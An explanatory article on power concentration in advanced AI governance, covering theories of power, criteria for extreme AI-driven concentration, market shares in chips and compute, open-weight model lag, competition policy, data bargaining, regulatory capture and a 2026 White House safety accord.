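# Power Concentration in the Governance of Advanced AI: Causes, Warning Signs and the Persistence of Inequality

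## What do power, concentration and governance defaults mean?

Power concentration in the governance of advanced AI occurs when a few companies, governments or people gain control of the most capable AI systems. The subject covers who builds these systems, who may use them and who writes the rules. It draws on sociology and political science, where scholars have debated the meaning of "power" for about a century, and on newer work about how AI could change who holds power. It also includes inequality, because existing rules may preserve today's advantages in a new order even if nobody plans to seize power.

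*Frontier AI* usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, with "general-purpose" meaning that one model can do many kinds of task. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or training, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *compute* as shorthand for computational resources: chips, data centres and the software that manages them. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that they represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Running a large model for many users still takes a great deal of compute, so publishing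 the weights spreads access to the model but not to the hardware.

### Power, visible and less visible

The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of power in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). He defined it as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out its own will despite resistance, whether that probability rests on wealth, office, charm, guns or anything else. Stead and Hobbs's 2026 framework, *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapts Weber's wording to define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist.

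The American political scientist Robert Dahl wanted something that a researcher could measure. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, an article of 1957, proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would keep right anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic off its normal course does. Dahl then split the relation into parts. The *base* is whatever A can draw on, the *means* is what A does with it, the *scope* is the set of responses A can obtain from B, and the *amount* is a difference between two probabilities:

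M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

Suppose a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the professor doesn't change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98.

Money, chips and legal mandates are all bases in this scheme. An observer may infer power from them, but the power itself lies in how others respond. Dahl also saw no valid way to add the parts of the scheme together. In his example, a professor can almost always get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination, while the local police can stop about half of the students who would otherwise overstay the parking limit. Dahl thought one could not say who has more power without treating the two relationships as comparable. Anyone who builds an index of power over AI faces the same problem.

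In a later study of New Haven, published in 1961, Dahl looked at whose preferences won on important disputed issues. He found that different groups won on different issues and concluded that the city had no ruling elite. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that the powerful can also keep a grievance from becoming an issue, through censorship or the handling of procedure. Steven Lukes went further, arguing that power can shape what people want, so that no conflict arises. An AI company might use these three kinds of power against a safety bill by defeating it in an open vote, keeping it from getting a hearing, or helping to convince the public that no such bill could work.

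Dahl's formula works fairly well for agenda-setting. If closing a hearing lowers the chance that a complaint surfaces, M is not zero. It works badly when people censor themselves because they expect a reaction, since A then does nothing and there is no act to compare with its absence. Preference-shaping is also hard to prove, because an observer who finds people content cannot easily tell whether they agree freely or because power has shaped what they want. The political scientist James Scott argued that much apparent consent among subordinate groups is a performance, and that they resist out of sight.

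### Four sources, and how one becomes another

Power can also be classified by the kind of organisation it comes from. *The Sources of Social Power*, a multi-volume history by the sociologist Michael Mann, distinguishes ideological, economic, military and political power, and treats them as partly independent of one another. Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* compares them to forms of energy in physics, because any one kind can turn into the others and none is the basic form.

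- **Ideological power** comes from organisations that supply meaning, shared norms and ritual. The Catholic Church turned it into economic power, since its answers about death, guilt and the purpose of life brought in money as well as loyalty.
- **Economic power** comes from the production, distribution and consumption of goods. European merchants turned it into military power when they lent states the money to raise larger armies.
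- **Military power** is organised physical violence. Warlords from outside China turned it into political power when they conquered Chinese states and ruled in their place.
- **Political power** is the regulation of a territory by a state. Medieval monarchs turned it into economic power: as Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) recount in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, they expropriated producers, defaulted on debts and gave productive resources to their allies.

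Many theorists treat military power as part of the state. Mann separates the two because most historical states did not control all the armed forces on their territory, and because generals can overthrow the government they formally serve.

### Market share, control and accountability

A company can dominate a market without being in charge, though much writing on AI moves quickly from one to the other. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced tools for making chips, yet it has never been free to sell them to China. According to DutchNews.nl's *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026), such sales have been blocked since 2019 as a result of US pressure. The Dutch government extended controls to ASML's second-best machines in 2023 and later that year partly revoked a licence the company already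 held.

So ASML lacks control over one of the largest decisions in its own business. It also lacks freedom from accountability, which means answering to nobody who can review a decision and reverse or punish it. In June 2026, news broke that the US commerce secretary had told ASML's executives he suspected one of the machines was operating in China. The company denied it and no evidence became public, but its shares fell. The pressure has since grown with the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would bar ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers have already bought. In *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, Quell (2026) reported the Dutch trade minister's objection that the company might be unable to do business in China at all. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's sales to come from China.

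ASML is still strong, with a third-quarter profit of €5 billion. Weber's account of monopolists covers such a company. A monopolist that can dictate terms to its trading partners has power over them, but that alone does not give it authority. Even a big bank that forces other banks into a cartel gains authority only once it can give them orders and expect obedience whatever the orders contain. Weber added that the transition from this kind of power to authority is gradual.

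Control can also lie with someone other than the person who appears to have it. Dahl imagined a corporation whose top officials always obey the policies the president announces. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had first proposed every one of those policies to the president.

Accountability can fail even when an organization has no market share, as when a ministry uses an AI system to decide who receives a benefit and allows no appeal. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, describes concentrated power as most problematic when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change provider or obtain review. A competing product helps people change provider, and perhaps negotiate, but does little for someone who needs an explanation or an appeal.

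### When concentration becomes extreme

Power concentration means that fewer actors hold a growing share of power and fewer others can check them. It is entrenched when people can no longer contest or reverse it through ordinary means such as elections, lawsuits, strikes or competition. Stead and Hobbs call it "extreme" only in a scenario that meets three conditions.

The first is **acquisition**, in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain the power. The group may have better models than everyone else because its lead grew slowly, because its lead opened suddenly when AI began to improve AI, or because it stole or seized the systems. It may have better access to chips and data centres. Or it may get more out of AI that others also have, as a government with a large security service could.

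The second is **disempowerment of the majority**. The group has to use its power, and use it severely. Stead and Hobbs list political, economic, coercive and epistemic routes (epistemic meaning control over what people know and believe). The list is close to Mann's, but its coercive category is broader than his military one because it includes policing and surveillance.

The third is **entrenchment**. Rulers have historically needed generals, spies and senior officials who might turn on them, and ordinary people to serve as workers and soldiers. Foreign rivals also overtook them, and they eventually died. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken all of these limits on rulers' power, and that a society dependent on AI systems would find it even harder to break away.

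An ordinary monopoly falls well outside the definition. Suppose one company sells all the cement in a country and overcharges builders. AI played no part in its rise, its customers keep their votes and wages, and a competition authority can break it up. A company would come closer to meeting the definition if it controlled AI infrastructure that governments and critical systems cannot do without, and used it to dictate terms. Stead and Hobbs count this as a route to economic disempowerment, but the company's power would also have to be beyond challenge to meet the definition.

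An existing dictatorship is harder to classify. Most of its inhabitants are already severely disempowered, and Stead and Hobbs acknowledge that repressive regimes cause grave harm and death today. But a dictator who took power without AI does not meet the first part of the definition. The regime may not meet the third part either, since a palace coup, a lost war or the dictator's death could end it. Because the definition picks out a new danger, it can exclude terrible regimes.

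A small ruling group might have sole control of the best models, and an army, police and civil service that run on AI systems loyal to it. It meets only the first part if it governs within the law, but also meets the second if it uses the systems to end elections and silence opponents. Entrenchment then becomes plausible for reasons that did not apply to the older dictatorship. The group no longer needs a coalition of officials or the labour of the population, and values built into the AI systems could outlast the founder. But entrenchment is only plausible, because systems malfunction, factions split and foreign governments intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who claims it does must explain why the available means of correction fail. The third part is also a prediction, because nobody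 can observe in an order's first year that it is irreversible.

The definition refers to "a majority of people" but does not specify whether this means a majority of a country or of the world, though Stead and Hobbs write elsewhere of global disempowerment. A ruling group with total control over a country of fifty million people would meet the definition if the majority is national. If it is global, the group would also have to dominate other countries.

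### Governance defaults

Power can also become concentrated without anyone deciding that it should. A *governance default* is the rule, procedure or distribution of authority that applies unless someone deliberately replaces it. For example, if a person dies without a will, the law determines how the estate is divided. In AI, if no law specifies who decides whether a new model is safe to release, the company that owns the model decides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks from general-purpose AI. If no rule assigns the rest, it falls by default on whoever suffers the harm.

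A deliberate policy differs from a default because somebody chose it for the case at hand and can be asked why. The same rule can be a default or a policy. If a legislature debates the release of AI models and votes to leave the decision to companies, it has made a policy, even though nothing changes in practice.

A default, the outcome that follows when parties fail to agree, can favor one side. Suppose ten countries have a treaty on trade in AI chips, and any change to it needs all ten votes. Nine want to stop a certain kind of sale, but the tenth profits from it and votes no, so the sales continue. If the sales instead lapsed each year unless all ten agreed to renew them, the tenth country's vote could no longer save them, and any one of the nine could end the trade. Every country has one equal vote in both versions, so the advantage shifts only because the default changed.

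A party that a default favours can often win by doing nothing, which makes its advantage easy to miss. Mann describes a *diffused* power, such as that of markets, that constrains people without any command. Long-standing defaults can feel much like the constraints of markets, which he says people usually experience as "impersonal, even natural".

The treaty votes are an example of *de jure* power, which laws and offices assign. *De facto* power comes from wealth, organisation, force or knowledge, whatever the law says. Medieval peasants, to use Acemoglu and colleagues' example, had no constitutional power but could sometimes organise a revolt. The two kinds tend to support each other. People with de jure power generally keep the institutions that gave it to them, and a rich group can press for rules that keep it rich. In Acemoglu and colleagues' framework, these are the two sources of persistence.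 A default therefore tends to last until the balance of power shifts substantially. They name new technology among the shocks that can cause such a shift.

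## Why does building advanced AI favour a few firms and countries?

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a training run and then $1 on serving each user. With n users,

average cost per user = $1 billion / n + $1

The average cost per user is $2 for a company with 1 billion users and $11 for a rival with 100 million. If both charge $3 per user, the larger company makes a profit of $1 billion. The rival loses $800 million, even if its model is equally good, and needs investors to cover the loss until it grows.

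Economists call a market a *natural monopoly* when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. In the example, one company can serve 1 billion people for $2 billion. Two companies that split those people would spend $3 billion in total, because each would train its own model. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly.

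Revenue from one model also helps pay for the next, which matters for countries as well as companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Chips, users and the supply chain

Developers with enough money for a training run still need to find chips to buy. Electric power was the usual limit on new data centres in 2024 and 2025. By 2026 the limit was chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, now dominate computer memory, which had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s before repeated booms and busts bankrupted many. A new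 chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so the supply of AI chips today depends on what a few cautious manufacturers invested several years ago. They invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022.

A shortage like this favours buyers who ordered early or whom the supplier trusts. TSMC has reserved capacity for customers with a long record of reliable demand, such as Apple, even at lower prices, and buyers have booked its 2-nanometre production through 2028. Long contracts can leave no capacity for newcomers at any price. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity even from Nvidia and Broadcom, but companies that large can at least pay the higher prices, and university researchers often can't. Congress approved $30 million in fiscal 2026 for a national programme that gives American researchers computing power. CNAS compared that with roughly $690 billion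 of investment by the big data-centre companies, or about $23,000 for every public dollar.

A company with many users may also learn more from them, because it can use their questions and corrections to train its next model, which then attracts more users. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that the first product in a market gets such data before any competitor. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies.

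Some companies own several parts of that chain. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that all three also run AI labs and host models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others on their clouds. Google also designs its own AI chips and builds AI into its search engine. A company that designs its own chips can legitimately save money because it doesn't pay another designer's profit margin. But the LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, warns that a cloud company with its own models could give them preference over a competitor's.

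Finally, a company can use its best model for AI research. If the model writes code and runs experiments well enough, the next model arrives sooner and is even better at research. This loop could create the sudden lead that Stead and Hobbs describe, but it would still need chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to serve users. In 2024, most of the research and training portion went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Automated researchers would also need to run experiments, so the loop should be fastest at companies that already have plenty of compute, and a chip shortage would slow it for everyone.

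### Who holds the chips

Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives it a smaller share of computing power, 65.5% of what five large suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google at about 22%. The two Nvidia figures cover different quarters, and sales value also reflects the company's high prices. Stanford HAI (2026) likewise puts Nvidia at just over 60% of all AI computing power.

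Google, Nvidia's main challenger in chip design, already owns more AI compute than anyone else, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s (a 2023 chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power), according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about twice the figure for the end of 2025.

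According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Stead and Hobbs wrongly write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds.

| Layer | Holder | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by sales value | Nvidia | 83% | Q1 2026 | Stead and Hobbs |
| AI chips, by computing power | Nvidia | 65.5% | Q4 2025 | Voronoi |
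| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | about 90% | 2026 | CNAS |
| Ownership of AI compute | Google | about 25% | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of AI compute | Five US companies | 71% | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of AI compute | Chinese companies | just over 5% | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Destination of AI compute | United States | 72% | since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Destination of AI compute | China | about 10% | since 2022 | Epoch AI |

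China has two figures because Epoch AI measured different things. The lower figure covers chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones. For the higher one, published in October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to work out where chips ended up, and included those that China makes itself. Smuggling could account for some of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. On either count China is a distant second. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. US export controls limit how far Huawei can catch up.

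All of these numbers are rough. Chip companies don't consistently publish their sales, and most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an upper bound about twice the lower. But an error of that size would not close the gap between China and the United States, or between TSMC and other chip manufacturers.

### The case against natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap, but they argue that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train. Serving ChatGPT's 900 million users costs perhaps $5 billion, and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. If spending $1 billion on training can open up that much revenue, several companies can afford to do it.

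The $1 billion leaves out most of the research. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget, implying about $17 billion in 2025. If half of that went on research and training, the cost that doesn't depend on the number of users was closer to $8 billion. An even split would match the opening example, in which a company with a billion users spends $1 per user on training and $1 on serving, so a rival that matched OpenAI's research with a tenth of its users would again have costs 5.5 times as high per user.

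Goldstein and Salib answer that a rival does not need to match the leader, because it can follow a few months behind. They give two reasons why following is cheap. The first is that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, so a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million two years later. They compare the leader to a railway company whose competitors can lay the same track at a price that halves every eight months.

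The other reason is that performance rises slowly with compute. It follows a power law, in which doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. Suppose it takes 1,000 times more. Then

performance = k × (compute)^0.1

where k is a constant, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches about 79% of its performance. The leader has spent ten times as much for the remaining fifth.

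Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek published a much better model, V3, and reported a training cost of just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib agree, but reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's method.

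Newcomers have also succeeded at the frontier. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and already had money and data centres, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Prices have fallen as well. In 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for its o3 model, then $1.25 later that year for the more capable GPT-5. Some people prefer one model for writing code and another for mathematics, so customers may keep paying for several.

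Goldstein and Salib are least convincing on user data. They argue that AI now improves mainly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever produced the right answers. Engineers can build those problems without any users, so user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant". This argument works for mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but less well for tasks where the only test is whether a customer was satisfied. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, identifies training directly on user feedback as a possible way for closed labs to pull ahead. If that works, having many users would again be an advantage.

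### How far behind are open-weight models?

If following the leaders is as easy as Goldstein and Salib think, open-weight models should stay close to the best closed ones, which only their owners can run or rent out. So far they have. Goldstein and Salib put the lag at about six months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated a lag of about three months for the best open-weight model. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

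Given these figures, a monopoly over models seems unlikely. A company could charge far more than its costs only for tasks that no open-weight model can yet perform, and only for a few months. Many customers will pay for that early access, though. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Because the lag is short, open models keep prices down on old tasks, but the leader keeps its advantage on new ones.

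A lag measured in months can also understate the gap in capability if progress speeds up. The four-month lag reported by Epoch AI corresponded to 8 points on its index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI research became twice as fast, a rival still four months behind would trail by about 16 points. In a field such as cybersecurity, having a capability six months before anyone else could matter a great deal, whatever happens to prices.

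Fast following also depends on companies continuing to publish their models' weights, which no rule requires them to do. A company that publishes its weights because it is behind has less reason to do so once it is ahead.

### Competing models on the same hardware

Competition among models does not by itself spread out control of the hardware, and it may even strengthen the hardware supplier. When several companies sell nearly identical models, the price falls towards the cost of running them, and much of that cost is chips and power. Suppose ten companies each sell a service for $1.05 that costs $1 to run, including 60 cents for chips. If the chip supplier raises its price by half, the running cost becomes $1.30, and all ten must raise their prices or lose money, so customers cannot avoid the increase by switching models.

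Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1% of it as profit because competition is so fierce. The rest of society could then receive most of the gains from AI. But they add that a company elsewhere in the supply chain might capture those gains instead, and they acknowledge that chips and cloud computing are substantially more concentrated than models. Their main argument leaves out both markets and the effects of owning several layers, so they show at most that one layer, AI models, is competitive.

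The leading AI labs rent much of their compute. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Both own very little hardware. OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the five best-resourced labs together probably used under half. That left compute for other users, although the labs' share may grow a good deal within a few years.

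Competing models still benefit users by making it harder for one company to decide what everyone may ask an AI system or what answers it gives. Someone with an open-weight model can also move it between cloud companies, but serving it to millions of people means renting from one of a few companies.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, thinks the list of dominant firms has hardly changed in years. In *Artificial Power* (2025), it argues that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon became dominant by gathering data, infrastructure and money, and that the same three things give firms an advantage in AI. It gives newcomers little weight because Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. It also argues that the field's preference for ever larger models benefits the companies that own the means to build them. Cloud companies can profit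 from the rush to build data centres even if AI disappoints.

Goldstein and Salib regard the same investments as ordinary finance. They argue that capital for new companies has to come from older successful ones, and that neither Microsoft nor the other investors own or control the newcomers outright. By Dahl's definition, Microsoft has power over OpenAI if it can get OpenAI to do something it would not otherwise do. A shareholding doesn't establish whether it can, and the two companies have often quarrelled. But a lab that rents nearly all its computing power has reason to avoid some quarrels, and outsiders would not see the ones it avoided.

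The figures support AI Now's account of hardware, where five companies have increased their share. Later figures give less support to its account of the business. In 2025 it wrote that no profitable uses of AI existed or were "even on the horizon". Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in about four months, as CNAS reported in May 2026. This doesn't show that Anthropic is profitable, but growth this fast gives an independent lab more bargaining power than AI Now expected.

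### Competition policy

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act before the market consolidates further. As Goldstein and Salib summarise the proposals, governments could regulate AI companies' prices and products as they do a utility's, finance competitors, build a public alternative, or require cooperative forms of governance. Goldstein and Salib reply that price regulation would be a mistake even if AI became a natural monopoly. They read the work of the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt as showing that innovation peaks when companies face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from an advance. Four leading firms, with others a few months behind, may be close to that point, so Goldstein and Salib advise governments to do nothing for now.

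ICLE, a research centre sceptical of antitrust action, makes a similar case in *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, arguing that regulators have investigated for several years without finding lasting market power or demonstrable harm. This is persuasive for models, but it is a weaker reason to leave the rest of the chain alone, because a dominant company there could do harm by quietly giving a rival worse terms.

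Other proposals concern the hardware. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* discusses "compute neutrality", limits on deals between suppliers and AI companies, and closer scrutiny of mergers between companies at different layers of the industry. A neutrality rule would require a cloud company to treat outside labs as it treats its own, which would directly address the LPE Project's concern. It wouldn't determine who gets chips during a shortage, and an authority would have to check whether a claimed shortage was real.

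Competition law is also slow, and it cannot add chipmaking capacity. A US court ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, a market it had dominated for well over a decade. Splitting a cloud company in two would give AI labs another supplier of computing power, but both halves would still buy chips made by TSMC. Over the next few years, competition authorities can probably help most by stopping the companies that own the hardware from shutting competitors out of the markets that depend on it.

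### Collective bargaining over data

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, focus on a different input, information. Because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero. Journalists, researchers and artists then struggle to earn a return on producing it, while companies that can gather and process it on a large scale collect most of its value. AI makes that processing much cheaper. Vincent and colleagues argue that, at the extreme, this could leave financial power and information with very few actors or even one.

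Vincent and colleagues propose that data producers form organisations to negotiate with AI companies. The organisations could ask for payment, reports on how a company uses the data, and limits on what it does with the resulting model. Because sellers who agree terms among themselves can look like a cartel, Vincent and colleagues want governments to give such groups a "safe harbor" from antitrust law. Members would also have to stop AI companies from taking the same material from the open web, or the group would have nothing to bargain with.

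Vincent and colleagues doubt that open models make bargaining unnecessary, because the best closed models may keep their lead and profiting from an open model may take capital. Both reasons fit the evidence on the open-weight gap and on hardware. Their proposal has a similar weakness, since it depends on AI companies needing the data. A newspaper with exclusive reporting has something valuable to withhold, but a group of writers whose work resembles millions of other pages does not, unless most of the other writers join them. If reinforcement learning continues to reduce the need for human text, even a large group may organise too late.

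The form of payment also matters. If each of the two companies in the opening example paid a flat licence fee of $1 billion, the larger company's cost would rise from $2 to $3 per user and the smaller one's from $11 to $21, so the smaller company would fall further behind. If they paid $1 per user instead, their costs would be $3 and $12, and the ratio between them would shrink from 5.5 to 4. A badly designed deal could therefore pay writers fairly but still reduce the number of AI companies they can negotiate with.

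Neither kind of fee changes who owns the chips. The terms on reporting and use might do more than the money to reduce the concentration of power, because people outside the AI companies could enforce them under a contract.

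## Why do regulators come to depend on the firms they oversee?

A contract or a law restrains an AI company only if somebody outside can tell whether the company is complying. The people best able to judge that usually work for the company, so officials ask them. Over time, officials may come to equate the industry's interests with the public's. *Regulatory capture* occurs when regulation is steered toward the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, notes that capture need not involve corruption. Regulatory capture is narrower than *captured democracy*, in which an elite controls the results of a whole political system.

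### Five firms against 100 million people

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often get their way against much larger ones. Suppose a proposed rule would earn five AI companies $100 million each and cost 100 million citizens $6 each. The companies would gain $500 million and the citizens would lose $600 million, so the rule would make the country $100 million poorer.

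One of the companies considers a $10 million lobbying campaign that would raise the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The campaign is worth $20 million to that company alone (0.2 × $100 million), so it makes sense even if the other four contribute nothing. A citizen can save at most $6, which is hardly worth the time it takes to read the bill. If every citizen gave 50 cents to oppose the rule, they would have $50 million, five times the company's lobbying budget. But anyone who keeps the 50 cents still benefits if the others pay, and Olson expected most people to keep it.

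Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson thought unions and professional associations managed it by offering members benefits that outsiders couldn't get, such as insurance. Small groups have free riders too, and their largest member often pays for most of a campaign.

Another economist, George Stigler, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that no company can do alone, such as pay subsidies, fix prices, hold back substitutes and keep out newcomers. By then, for example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Stigler also studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where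 railways carried freight over short distances and so faced the most competition from trucks.

An AI company could seek the same kind of protection. If a licence for each new model cost $20 million, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay, but a start-up might have to give up. Companies can also gain from weak rules or none, and much of the recent argument over AI is about that possibility.

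### How companies gain influence

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) expects regulatory capture in AI because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how capture happens for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics and nine information management. The experts worried mostly about weak or missing regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. The counts show what experts noticed early in the debate, before the industry began spending heavily on elections, and don't measure how much any channel changed the rules.

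The simplest reason is that regulators need **information** from firms. An official who wants to know whether a safety test works has to ask someone who has run it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that companies can also send an agency so much technical material that neither its staff nor public-interest groups can work through it. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee compared public comments on 40 rules from four US agencies with the final texts. The agencies tended to change the rules in the direction businesses had asked for, but did not do the same for other commenters.

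**Access to models** matters more in AI than in many other industries. An AI regulator can buy the public product, as a food inspector can, but that product reveals little about unreleased models, training records or the company's own test results. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test new models before release. The institute had no power to demand access, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

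Staff move between government and the AI industry. Governments need people who understand the technology, most of whom have worked in the industry, and an official may hope to work there later. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force. Kupor was previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. His career doesn't show that he favours the firm, and it probably makes him harder to fool.

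Elon Musk is a more direct example because he led DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, in 2025 while he owned the AI company xAI. The AI Now Institute warned that he could train xAI's models on the government data DOGE had obtained.

AI companies spend money on lobbying and elections. OpenAI reported $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also reported about $3 million for 2025, and Meta about $26 million, though Meta lobbies on much besides AI. These sums are small for the companies. Anthropic's was about 0.03% of its annualised revenue, which was $9 billion before its growth in early 2026.

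Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It reported raising $125 million in 2025, mostly from backers such as Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It prefers light national rules to state laws, and its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Such spending can also lead other politicians to drop AI bills to avoid becoming targets.

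The five companies in the example all wanted the same rule, but real AI companies often disagree. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Rival spending makes it harder for the industry to win as a bloc. But it also means that money from the industry funds both sides, and a position that no AI company likes may go unfunded.

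Bachrach and Baratz objected that Dahl looked only at open disputes and so missed **control of the agenda**. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI companies influence which risks policymakers treat as urgent, and that addiction to AI products and the loss of human skills get too little attention as a result. The AI Now Institute likewise complains that the best-known debates, about existential risk and technical bias, are remote from most people's working lives. Industry influence is only one possible explanation for these priorities. Some of the loudest warnings about existential risk come from people who want to stop the companies altogether, and policymakers may rank catastrophes first because they would do more harm.

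### The White House Accord

Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI), signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

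1. Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they will write most of the detail.

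The original text had no deadlines. Stan reports that the companies agreed to some in early December. Each must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to hold a meeting of its board committee by the January date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all of its deadlines before any outside audit is complete.

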